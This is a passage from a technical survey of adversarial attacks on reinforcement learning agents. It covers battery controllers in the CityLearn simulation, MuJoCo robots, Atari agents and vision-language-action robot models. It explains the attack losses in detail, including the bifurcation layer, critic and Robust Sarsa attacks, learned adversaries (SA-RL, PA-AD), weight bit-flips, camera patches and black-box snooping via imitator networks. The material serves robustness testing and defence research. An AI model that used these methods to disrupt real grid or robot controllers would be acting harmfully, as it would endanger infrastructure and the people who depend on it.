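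*The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that the new action was on average only two or three steps from the old one. The attacks turned charging into discharging, or the reverse, in only 6% to 8% of hours. A small change, such as charging the battery at 40% instead of 50%, does almost no harm.

For the targeted attack, the researchers trained a second PPO agent with the victim's reward multiplied by −1. At each hour, this agent output its estimate of the worst action, usually a large charge or discharge, and the Brendel–Bethge attack searched for an observation that would make the victim take it. Electricity use more than tripled, but the average perturbation, measured by its largest component, was 0.29 on features scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 0.027 for the untargeted version. Some temperature readings changed by several degrees. ACG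 reached the target action only about a quarter of the time, even with a perturbation budget of 0.7.

Broda-Milian tried to shrink these perturbations by tuning the attack, but this didn't help. Agents trained for only 50 episodes required smaller perturbations, but still about two thirds as large as those for an agent trained for 500.

### One loss for a group of actions

Broda-Milian first tried to make the battery discharge by targeting single actions on the other side of zero, one after another, and failed at every budget up to 0.1. The alternative was to accept any action on that side, since an attacker who wants the battery to discharge doesn't need a particular rate.

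Let $z_i$ be the logit for action $i$ and $y$ the action the agent chose on the clean observation. The difference-of-logits loss is

$$\mathrm{DL}=z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i$$

The attacker lowers it, and once it is negative some other action has won. To rule out near-identical actions, the grouped version compares $z_y$ only with a set $G$ of acceptable targets:

$$\mathrm{GDL}=z_y-\max_{i\in G}z_i$$

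The set $G$ contains every discharge action when the agent would charge, and every charge action when it would discharge. The attack can then target whichever of these actions is easiest to reach.

Attack libraries don't include this loss, so the researchers built the grouping into the network. They added a final layer, the bifurcation layer, that outputs only the highest charge logit and the highest discharge logit. Applying the ordinary DL loss to these two logits has the same effect as GDL, so the attack code doesn't need to change.

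The paper treats the two forms as equivalent, but they can differ during the attack. Suppose the agent chooses to charge at 50%, which has a logit of 5, while charging at 40% has a logit of 4 and the best discharge action has a logit of 3. If a perturbation lowers only the first logit, to 2, GDL is 2 − 3 = −1 and the attack appears to have succeeded, although the agent now charges at 40%. The bifurcation layer compares 4 with 3, so its difference is 1. It is the better measure because its difference is negative only when a discharge action has the highest logit.

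### A second output for a continuous action

A continuous agent has no logits to group because its network outputs a single number $y$. The bifurcation layer turns this number into the pair $(y,-y)$, and the larger entry determines the "label". The label is charging if $y$ is positive and discharging if $y$ is negative, which gives the continuous action a decision boundary at zero.

For a positive clean action, the DL loss is $y-(-y)=2y$, so lowering it pushes the action down. For a negative one it is $-2y$, and the action goes up. Both cases fit in one formula:

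$$L(\tilde s)=2\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\pi(s)\big)\,\pi(\tilde s)$$

Squared error has zero gradient at the clean observation. The gradient of this loss at that point is plus or minus twice the policy's gradient, so it is zero only if the policy's gradient is zero.

For the earlier policy $\pi(s)=\tanh(2s_1-3s_2)$, the action at $s=(0.2,-0.1)$ is 0.604, and the gradient of $L$ is $2\times0.635\times(2,-3)=(2.54,-3.81)$. To lower the loss, the attacker reduces $s_1$ and raises $s_2$, each by $\epsilon$, which changes the value inside the tanh to $0.7-5\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the action falls to 0.422. This is the stronger of the two attacks that squared error could find, and it takes one step and no random start.

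The action reaches zero at $\epsilon=0.14$, so a slightly larger budget reverses its sign. With $\epsilon=0.15$, the action becomes −0.05. A squared-error attack with the same budget would end at 0.896 if its random start raised the action, so an agent that was already charging would only charge faster.

With a single action component, PGD on $L$ takes the same sign steps as a targeted attack aimed at the opposite end of the action's range, so the layer doesn't improve the optimisation. It provides a rule for choosing the direction and makes a continuous agent compatible with software written for classifiers.

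The choice of classification loss still matters. When $y$ is positive, cross-entropy on the pair $(y,-y)$ has a slope of $-2/(1+e^{2y})$ with respect to $y$, which shrinks towards zero as $y$ grows. In Broda-Milian's tests, replacing DL with cross-entropy lowered the success rate of an otherwise identical ACG attack by eight percentage points. The popular difference-of-logits *ratio* can't be used here because it needs at least three logits.

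### How much the layer added

The researchers repeated their PGD attack on the SAC agent with the layer in place, keeping $\epsilon=0.05$, and ran both versions on the discrete PPO agent. They started each run with a step of 0.01 and halved it four times.

| Victim and attack | Electricity use | Daily peaks | Hour-to-hour swings | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
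| SAC, bifurcated | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| Discrete PPO, direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| Discrete PPO, bifurcated | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

The layer increased the damage to both agents. For SAC, the average change in the action rose from 0.583 to 0.957, where actions range from −1 to 1. Squared, absolute and Huber error all gave the same result in the direct attack, as expected with one action component.

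Part of the gain probably comes just from the direction in which the attack pushes the action. Nothing in the direct attack favors reversing an action over exaggerating it, and exaggerating achieves little when the battery is charging near its limit. But if the direct attack had pushed each way half the time, it should have reversed about 48% of decisions, and it reversed only 27%. The zero gradient at its starting point may explain some of the remaining gap. If so, a direct attack with several random restarts would have been a fairer comparison.

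The perturbation budget was also large. Without further limits, some of the perturbed readings were physically impossible, such as negative sunlight. In a later test with smaller perturbations, keeping every feature between 0 and 1 cut the damage by more than a third.

With the bifurcation layer, ACG did less harm than PGD, even though it had ten times as many steps and usually beats PGD on image classifiers. It reversed 92% of the SAC agent's decisions, almost as many as PGD, but changed the action by only 0.568 on average. Broda-Milian concluded that the loss itself was not optimal, since the better optimiser had caused less damage.

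Early stopping may be a simpler explanation. ACG can stop when the label changes, which for the pair $(y,-y)$ happens as soon as the action crosses zero, while the PGD code always ran for its full 100 iterations. The actions under ACG did cluster near zero. Broda-Milian mentions this difference but didn't test it. Anyone who uses the layer should turn early stopping off, because a classifier attack counts as successful even if it barely reverses the action, which does almost no harm to a battery.

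Another experiment in the thesis gives better evidence against the loss. Reversing every decision tends to produce several hours of charging in a row, and a full battery cannot charge any further. Broda-Milian therefore alternated the target, charging in one hour and discharging in the next. Alternating made the SAC agent waste more electricity than plain reversal did, but it failed on the discrete PPO agent, where it hit its target only 36% of the time, compared with 62% for plain reversal. So even for a battery, the worst action depends on the hours before and after, and isn't always the opposite of the agent's choice.

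### Are discrete actions safer?

The discrete agent fared better than SAC in every PGD comparison. But the two differ in their training algorithm as well as their actions, so the researchers added a PPO agent with continuous actions. They attacked all three agents using bifurcated PGD with a budget of at most 0.03 per feature, to keep the readings plausible. The table gives the adversarial regret, which here means how much the attack increased each measure.

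| Victim | Electricity use | Daily peaks | Hour-to-hour swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete PPO | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| Continuous PPO | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

Under attack, the discrete agent's performance on electricity use fell about a quarter as much as the continuous PPO agent's. Broda-Milian and colleagues attribute this to the action space. They also note that the discrete agent performed about as well as SAC without an attack, so its robustness did not come at the expense of normal performance.

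The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests because the comparison doesn't isolate the action space. The continuous PPO agent kept getting stuck in a policy that never used the battery properly, and it needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to catch up. On hour-to-hour swings, SAC actually lost less performance than the discrete agent.

Discrete actions also have drawbacks in some tasks. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) found that three thrust settings were enough for a spacecraft to inspect another object. Continuous thrust remained best for docking, and the compromises tested in the study still made the controls chatter.

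Work on larger robot models gives little support for a general rule that bins make an agent more robust. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and some of them divide each movement into bins, as the CityLearn agent does. *AttackVLA* (2025) compared three such models and found that those with simple bins tended to be more vulnerable than one with a more elaborate encoding of its actions. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrupted stored weights instead of observations. One to five flipped bits were enough to defeat both a model with binned actions and a model that output real numbers directly. Models that build up a continuous action over many small steps took roughly 100 to 300 flips to defeat. These attacks and networks are too different from those in the battery test to overturn its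 result, but the findings make it hard to recommend bins as a defence without testing the particular agent.

### Training against an adversary

The researchers also tried to make the discrete agent more robust through alternating training with a learned adversary (ATLA). A second agent learns to disturb the victim's observations, then the victim learns to cope with the disturbances, and the two steps repeat. The adversary, a SAC agent, could shift each feature by a separate amount, for example 0.16 for the outdoor temperature and 0.52 for the electricity price. When Broda-Milian allowed larger shifts, the victim learned never to charge or discharge, which is a useless policy, though an attacker can hardly make it worse.

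With the smaller shifts, training protected the agent against the kind of attack it was designed for, and a new learned adversary that was not used in training had almost no effect. Each gradient attack also degraded the trained agent's performance less than the ordinary agent's. However, the trained agent used more electricity without an attack, and the ordinary agent still consumed less under untargeted attacks. Training did improve peaks and swings under attack. The researchers advise against ATLA as a general defence against white-box attacks in CityLearn, though it helped more against an attack computed on a copy of the agent.

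The success rates help explain the mixed result. ACG changed 99.1% of the ordinary agent's actions and 99.0% of the trained agent's. For the bifurcated attack with plausible readings, the rate rose from 39.0% to 44.7%. So the network remained about as easy to fool, but the agent had learned a policy in which wrong actions did less harm. An analysis of the agent's inputs showed that it relied more on the time and date, which the adversary had not been allowed to alter, and less on the battery's charge. An attacker who could alter the time and date might undo much of that gain, but the experiment didn't test this.

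ATLA failed on SAC. Training collapsed at the same budget. At half that budget, the agent adapted once, then collapsed when the adversary was updated.

### When reversing the sign does no harm

All of these results come from one simulated building with one battery, where zero separates taking electricity from giving it back. A car on a straight road, by contrast, makes tiny steering corrections to either side, so changing +0.01 to −0.01 counts as a reversal but has no important effect. A throttle that runs from 0 to 1 never changes sign, so the tester would have to pick another dividing point $c$ and use the pair $(y-c,\,c-y)$, which again requires knowing which actions are dangerous.

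The timing of an attack also matters little in CityLearn. Broda-Milian tested an attack that disturbs the agent only in states it rates as valuable, a method that works in the video game Pong, where one badly timed move loses the ball. In CityLearn it did no better than attacking at random hours, because the simulated grid has unlimited capacity and no single mistake causes a blackout. Damage adds up over time, so it makes sense for an attacker to reverse as many decisions as possible. A few well-timed errors may matter more than hundreds of reversals for a walking robot.

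### Several actions at once

The layer can't handle several action components just by adding a pair of logits for each. Suppose an agent's two torques are $2s_1-3s_2$ and $s_1+4s_2$. At $s=(0.5,0.1)$ they equal 0.7 and 0.9, so the four logits are 0.7, −0.7, 0.9 and −0.9, and the label is "second torque positive". A classifier attack then succeeds as soon as the first torque exceeds the second, even if neither has changed sign.

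Adding up one loss per component avoids this but creates a conflict between the components. To lower the sum of the two torques, $3s_1+s_2$, the attacker reduces both observations. With $\epsilon=0.2$, this lowers the second torque from 0.9 to −0.1 but raises the first from 0.7 to 0.9. No perturbation within that budget reverses both torques, so the attacker has to decide which one matters more.

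Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, with a robot arm that has seven action components, six of them divided into 256 bins each. Moving to a neighbouring bin shifts the movement by only about 0.007, so, as in CityLearn, it has almost no effect. Their attack places a printed patch in the camera's view and pulls each chosen component towards the end of its range that is farther from the correct action. For a range centred on zero, the pair $(y,-y)$ gives the same direction.

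The distinction mattered mainly when they computed the patch on one model and used it on another. In one set of tasks, aiming at the far end of a single component caused 98.8% of attempts to fail, compared with 60.8% for avoiding the correct bin. On the model for which they had computed the patch, an attack that only avoided the correct bins also made nearly every task fail.

Some components of the action mattered much more than others. In a targeted version of the attack, Wang, Han and colleagues held one component at zero. When it was any of the three that move the hand through space, over 99% of attempts failed in simulation, compared with 23.5% without an attack. Holding rotation about one axis at zero made 67.6% fail, and they explain the lower figure by saying the tasks hardly needed that rotation. Stopping the arm from moving along one axis was therefore enough to make it fail almost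 every time, without reversing any movement.

As a practical compromise, a tester can apply the pair $(y_i,-y_i)$ to one torque at a time and see which one makes the robot fall. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack can control a single component on simulated robots that act from camera images. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, PGD steered a chosen component into a narrow target range in 37% to 77% of cases, depending on the task, and the paper's own trained attack did so in 91% to 99%. The paper didn't report how much reward the robots lost when only that component was controlled.

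The other option is to fix one direction for the whole action vector. Gao and colleagues did this in their attack on weights, to avoid the zero gradient of squared deviation. They maximised $\langle a-a_{\text{clean}},u\rangle$, the movement of the action along a fixed vector $u$ whose entries are all 1. On one model this needed about a tenth as many bit flips as a loss that rewarded movement in any direction. On a model with binned actions, three flips reduced the robot's success rate to 0% when the attack pushed every component up, and to 5% when it pushed every component down. For a fragile robot arm, pushing consistently in one direction may therefore matter more than the exact direction chosen.

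## Attacks that aim to lower the return

The effects of an agent's actions add up over an episode, so a steady push in one direction can do more harm than larger pushes that cancel out. An attacker who wants to lower the return therefore needs to estimate how an action taken now affects later rewards. The methods differ mainly in how far ahead they estimate this effect.

### Two steps beside a drop

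Suppose a vehicle drives along a path with a drop on its left and open grass on its right. Its sideways position starts at 0, and each action $a$ adds $a$ to it. Every step earns a reward of $1-|a|$, and the vehicle falls if its position goes below −0.6, which subtracts 10 from the return. The victim always steers straight, so its clean action is 0 at both steps. Within the perturbation budget, the attacker can change each action to any value from −0.4 to 0.5.

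| Attack | Two actions | Final position | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest change of action | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Steady push to the left | −0.4, −0.4 | −0.8 | −8.8 |

An attacker who maximises the change in the action pushes right at both steps, and the vehicle ends up on the grass. Smaller pushes to the left would send it over the edge. An attacker who minimises the immediate reward also misses these pushes, because at the first step a push of 0.5 lowers the reward more than a push of −0.4.

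In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sorted the common attacks into four types, including MAD. They proved that every type can miss the worst perturbation, using a small decision problem constructed for each. In a typical case, the most damaging attacker first leads the agent towards a trap, even though that step alone does little harm.

### Following the gradient of Q

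The cheapest estimate of future reward is the action-value function $Q$. Pattanaik and colleagues used it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) to steer agents towards actions with low values. For continuous actions, this critic attack looks for

$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}Q\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,Q\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)=J(\tilde s)^\top\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\pi(\tilde s)}$$

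The vector $\nabla_a Q$ shows which changes in the torques would lower the expected return, and the Jacobian $J$ shows which changes in the observation produce them. The attacker can therefore choose between torques by their effect on the expected return, which squared error does not measure.

The true state $s$ stays in the first argument of $Q$, since the attack changes only what the victim observes. If the code puts $\tilde s$ in both the policy and the first argument of $Q$, the attacker can lower the estimate by moving the critic's input to a worse state, without changing the action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by blocking the gradient through the critic's first input.

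The attacker can conveniently take $Q$ from the victim's own critic, but it can be misleading. A well-trained DDPG actor outputs the action that its critic rates highest. Unless that action is at its limit, $\nabla_a Q$ is close to zero there, so the direction of the first sign step may depend mostly on leftover training error. A random start helps, as it does with MAD. The critic is also reliable only near actions that the agent tried during training, whereas the attacker looks for unusual ones. PPO agents have no such critic, since PPO learns $V$ and not $Q$.

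Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ran Pattanaik and colleagues' critic-based attack on DDPG agents with a budget of 0.05. The attack lowered the agent's return by 1% in a continuous version of MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and raised it by 0.4% in LunarLander, where the agent lands a simulated craft. An attacker that they trained by reinforcement learning lowered the same two agents' returns by 10.4% and 17.9%, so the critic-based attack was too weak to reveal how vulnerable the agents were.

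Even a perfect critic does not account for later attack steps, because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ measures the expected return when nobody disturbs the victim after action $a$. On the path, moving to −0.4 and then driving straight earns 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, while moving to 0.5 and then driving straight earns 1.5. The critic attack therefore pushes the vehicle right, as MAD does, and the vehicle never comes near the drop.

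### A new critic for a fixed victim

Robust Sarsa, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the victim's critic with a Q-network trained specially for the attack. The attacker lets the victim run undisturbed, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits a network $Q_\phi$ by minimising

$$\sum_t\big[r_t+\gamma Q_\phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_t\max_{\hat a\in B(a_t)}\big[Q_\phi(s_t,\hat a)-Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)\big]^2$$

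The reward term trains the network to satisfy the Bellman equation for the victim's behaviour, using sequences of state, action, reward, state, action (hence the name Sarsa). The $\lambda$ term penalises the network if a small change in the action, within a ball $B(a_t)$, changes its estimate a lot. This smooths $Q_\phi$ around the actions that the attacker will search, so its gradient is less likely to point towards a spurious local minimum. If $\lambda$ is too large, $Q_\phi$ becomes flat and its gradient carries no information.

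The method works on PPO agents, and training takes fairly little compute. Andam and colleagues used 200,000 simulated steps per Q-network without the smoothing term and 1 million with it. The attacker still needs the victim's weights, because the gradient has to pass through the policy.

Robust Sarsa gives the attacker a better estimate of $Q^\pi$, but it doesn't remove the blind spot, so the attacker would still push right on the path.

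### Searching through a learned model of the dynamics

To plan over several steps, the attacker has to predict where the disturbed actions will lead. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, proposed a two-step method for this. The two steps are stages of the method and not moments in the episode:

1. Train a network $f$ on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action.
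2. During the attack, search for perturbations that make the predicted future as bad as possible.

For a plan of $H$ steps from the current state $\hat s_0=s$, the search can take the form

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{H-1}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{H}c(\hat s_k),\qquad \hat s_{k+1}=f\big(\hat s_k,\,\pi(\hat s_k+\delta_k)\big),\qquad \|\delta_k\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

A common choice for $c$ is the distance to a failure state, such as the robot lying on the ground. Both $f$ and $\pi$ are neural networks, so PGD can follow the gradient through the whole chain. The attacker can then apply the first perturbation, observe the true next state and search again, which keeps the model's errors from building up.

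On the path, an attacker that plans two steps ahead finds the fall. If it minimizes the distance to the drop, it pushes left even when it plans only one step ahead, because −0.4 is closer to the drop than 0.5 is. A well-chosen failure state can therefore make up for a short plan, but the tester has to know in advance what failure looks like. The return can also collapse in ways the tester did not anticipate, such as when a robot stands still for the whole episode.

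Weng and colleagues tested their method on four MuJoCo tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Fish (swimming), Walker and Humanoid. They found that it degraded the agents' performance and drove them into unsafe states much more effectively and efficiently than attacks without a dynamics model.

The model doesn't have to be very accurate. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) extended the approach to teams of agents, including an Ant robot whose four agents each control two joints. The training data came from random actions, so that the model would not fit only the states that the trained policy visits. Attacks using a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples were about as strong as attacks using a model trained for 100 passes over a million. This is probably because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which a rough model can often get right.

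*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a more recent attack that learns a one-step dynamics model from recorded demonstrations. The attack feeds the perturbed observation only to a stand-in for the victim's policy and gives the dynamics model the clean observation. This is the same precaution as keeping the true state in the first argument of $Q$.

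### The attacker's own decision problem

Instead of planning afresh at each step, an attacker can learn by trial and error which perturbations pay off in the long run. Russo and Proutiere wrote this down as a Markov decision process in which the attacker is the agent:

- The state is the true state $s$.
- The attacker's action is a perturbed observation $\tilde s\in B(s)$.
- The victim acts on $\tilde s$, so the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$.
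- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward multiplied by −1.

The victim's weights are fixed, so for the attacker the victim is just another part of the environment, like gravity or the floor. Let $\chi$ be the attacker's policy, which maps each true state to a perturbed observation, and let $\pi\circ\chi$ be the behaviour of a victim that sees only what $\chi$ shows it. At every step the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the same holds for their expected totals:

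$$V^{\chi}(s)=-V^{\pi\circ\chi}(s)$$

An attacker's policy that maximises the left side therefore minimises the victim's value. Any finite decision process of this kind has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, so the worst-case attacker needs neither memory nor randomness. This is the attacker that Zhang and colleagues described with a minimum in the Bellman equation. If the victim keeps a memory of past observations, the attacker's state must include that memory.

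For a deterministic victim, Russo and Proutiere derived a similar relation for the action values:

$$Q^{\chi}(s,\tilde s)=-Q^{\pi\circ\chi}\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

The critic attack minimises $Q^{\pi}$, whereas the optimal attack minimises $Q^{\pi\circ\chi}$, which accounts for later perturbations. On the path, $Q^{\pi\circ\chi}$ under the best attacker is −8.8 for the action −0.4 and 1 for the action 0.5, so the attacker now pushes left at the first step.

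Zhang, Chen, Boning and Hsieh trained such attackers for MuJoCo robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which introduced ATLA. Later work calls the attack SA-RL. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train the attacker using only states and rewards, without access to the victim's weights. Russo and Proutiere suggest training the attacker for other goals, by rewarding it for the energy the victim uses or for making a controlled system oscillate.

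The drawback of SA-RL is the size of the attacker's action. The attacker outputs a whole observation, which for the Ant in these experiments means 111 numbers, although the aim is only to influence 8 torques. Many of the perturbations it tries will produce nearly the same torques, so much of the exploration yields no new information. The problem is worse with images. When Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL against a DQN agent that plays Pong, the agent's score fell only from 21 to 20.

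Russo and Proutiere reduced the Pong screen to four numbers, the positions of the ball and the two bats, and let the attacker shift one of them by a single pixel. After 500 training episodes, the victim's score was close to the lowest possible. This method works only if an expert can find such a short description of the observation.

### PA-AD: learn the action, compute the observation

Sun and colleagues reduced the attacker's problem for any victim whose weights are known. Someone who has the policy network doesn't need trial and error to find out how observations affect actions, because the gradient shows it. Only the effect of actions on future reward remains to be learned. Their method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), repeats these steps:

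1. A "director", which is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and outputs an action $\hat a$ that it wants the victim to take.
2. A gradient step looks for an observation in $B(s)$ that brings the victim's action closer to $\hat a$. Sun and colleagues call this part the "actor", but it has no weights of its own.
3. The victim acts, and the director receives the negative of its reward.

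For the Ant, the director outputs 8 numbers instead of 111. If step 2 finds the exact optimum, the best director still produces the attack that lowers the return the most.

There is some confusion about what step 2 optimises. For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues minimise the distance between the victim's action and the target $\hat a$, as in the targeted attack described earlier. For agents that choose among discrete actions at random, they treat $\hat a$ as a direction and push the policy as far along it as possible:

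$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\;\|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s),\,\hat a\big)$$

The paper states that its MuJoCo experiments used the version for deterministic agents with continuous actions, which has no $\lambda$. But it also reports results on Ant and Walker2d for different values of $\lambda$, and those for $\lambda=1$ are identical to its main results. Andam and colleagues say the original work used the cosine loss. The published MuJoCo results therefore probably come from the direction version.

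Andam and colleagues' description is inconsistent too. Their main text gives the squared distance to $\hat a$, but according to their appendix, advrl, their library of attacks and defences, maximises $\|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|$, which doesn't contain $\hat a$. Taken literally, this formula would make PA-AD a form of MAD, because the attack would not depend on the director. It is probably a misprint, but anyone who runs PA-AD from either group's code should check the loss there first.

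The choice of loss matters because the worst torque isn't always the most extreme one. A moderate torque might make a robot's foot catch on a step that a larger torque would clear. With the target loss, PGD can stop at the moderate torque, while the direction loss rewards going further. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one worst attack always pushes the policy as far as possible, but their proof concerns probabilities over discrete actions and doesn't apply to torques. Their implementation takes a single FGSM step, which moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$ even if the target is close, so the two losses behave more alike.

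Like MAD, the direction loss has no useful gradient at the clean observation, and the cosine is undefined there. The code therefore needs a random start or a small constant in the denominator.

### What the attacks achieved

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The PA-AD results come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, and the Robust Sarsa results come from the strongest of 30 Q-networks.

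| Robot | ε | Clean | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa lowered the return more than MAD did on every robot, and the attackers trained by reinforcement learning lowered it further. PA-AD had its largest lead over SA-RL on the Ant, which has by far the longest observation, but it was less effective than SA-RL on HalfCheetah. PA-AD also trained faster, taking 3.76 hours on the Ant compared with 4.88 for SA-RL.

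SA-RL can also do poorly when the observation is short. In the version of MountainCar with discrete actions, the observation has two numbers and the lowest possible return is −200. SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's return to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45 in the same number of training steps. Sun and colleagues attribute SA-RL's weaker result to sparse rewards, which give an attacker that starts from random perturbations little to learn from.

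PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in agents that had looked robust. An Ant agent trained with ATLA had a return of 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under SA-RL, the kind of attacker it had trained against. PA-AD cut its return to 220 with the same budget.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because a much larger comparison produced a different ranking. Andam and colleagues attacked agents from 18 combinations of six robust training methods and three robots. Robust Sarsa gave the lowest return in ten of them, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, even though they trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers per agent and only 432 for Robust Sarsa. One Walker2d agent trained against PA-AD earned 3,737 under PA-AD and 4,701 under SA-RL, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

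So an attack with a blind spot often beat two attacks that are optimal in theory. The theory describes the best solution to the attacker's decision problem, but training may not find it, and whether it does depends heavily on the training settings. Fitting a Q-network to a fixed victim is easier than training a second agent, which may explain part of the result. The victims also differed, since Sun and colleagues' table covers agents with no robust training. A tester who has the resources should run all three attacks.

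### Attacks that hold back

An attacker that does as much harm as possible is suitable for testing, but it can ruin adversarial training because an agent that fails at everything gets no useful feedback. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from large errors in its observations on open ground, but the same errors make it fall every time on the bridge. If the bridge is the only route, no amount of training will help.

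Their solution is to limit the harm instead of only the size of the perturbation. For each state and action, they compare the best achievable value without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{clean}}$, with the best achievable value under the worst attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if it leaves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap achievable:

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

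If the two values are 1,000 and 200, an attack with $\alpha=0.6$ must allow some policy to achieve a value of at least 680. The rule applies to the policy best adapted to the attack, so a particular victim may still earn less.

These optimal values are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. It chooses the direction and size of the perturbation separately. The direction comes from an existing attack, which is the critic attack in the main experiments. A learned Q-network then predicts the return for 40 possible sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and the method looks for the largest size that respects the limit. During training, it draws the actual size at random from a distribution based on this value, so that the Q-network is trained on the whole range of sizes.

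Schott, Gherbi and colleagues tested this on a SAC agent for HalfCheetah. They first kept the agent's weights fixed and limited perturbations to an ℓ2 size of 0.3. A smaller $\alpha$ led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then continued training the agent under attack for 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the range of test perturbations, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against a single fixed size coped well only with attacks of about that size. Agents trained against random sizes were more broadly robust, but they still earned lower returns than the agent trained with $\alpha=0.6$, with or without an attack. The experiments covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and only attacks on observations.

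A reward-preserving attack would be too weak a test of a finished agent, since it reduces the perturbation in the places, like the bridge, where a real attacker would attack hardest. It could still help a tester compare levels of severity, because lowering $\alpha$ in steps shows how the agent's return falls as the attacker becomes less restrained.

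## Attacking an agent whose network is hidden

Most of the attacks so far compute gradients through the victim's network, but a tester doesn't always have access to it. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) point out that the control loops inside grid equipment, such as solar inverters, are often trade secrets.

When an agent's network is hidden, the attacks a tester can use depend on what access remains. Some testers have only recordings of the agent's observations and actions. Others can send the agent observations and read its actions, and some of these can also see the rewards. In the most restricted case, the tester can only control another agent in the same environment.

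### Training a copy from recordings

The simplest use of a recording is to replay it. An attacker who wants a battery to charge can show its controller a recorded observation that previously led to charging. Broda-Milian and colleagues caution that the agent may rarely take the desired action, or may take it only in situations very unlike the present one, and that the attacker may be unable to alter some features, such as the controller's clock.

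The snooping attack, from Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, creates new observations instead:

1. Record the victim's observations and actions.
2. Train a proxy network, called an imitator, to predict the action from the observation.
3. At each step of the test, compute a gradient attack on the imitator.
4. Give the perturbed observation to the victim.

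The attack can work even if the imitator is quite inaccurate. Suppose the victim's action is $\tanh(2s_1-3s_2)$, as in the earlier example, and the imitator has learned $\tanh(s_1-4s_2)$. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it finds the same perturbation with the imitator as it would with the victim's own weights. If the imitator had the wrong sign for $s_1$, the perturbation would change the value inside the victim's tanh by only $\epsilon$, instead of $5\epsilon$.

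Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents on four Atari games. Random noise alone harmed ordinary agents, so they used agents trained with noise, which ensured that any damage came from the attack. Perturbations computed on the imitator did about as much harm as those computed on a second agent trained in the victim's own environment.

The researchers also tested proxies for an attacker who cannot see the actions. Attacks using a network that predicted the future return from each observation generally needed larger perturbations. A network that predicted only the next screen was usually the weakest proxy, but it was about as effective as the imitator in the game Breakout. An attacker may therefore be able to harm an agent without knowing its goal.

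An iterative attack with momentum did no better than a single FGSM-style step. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that extra iterations fit the perturbation to features of the proxy that the victim doesn't share. A tester who works with a proxy should therefore try both attacks.

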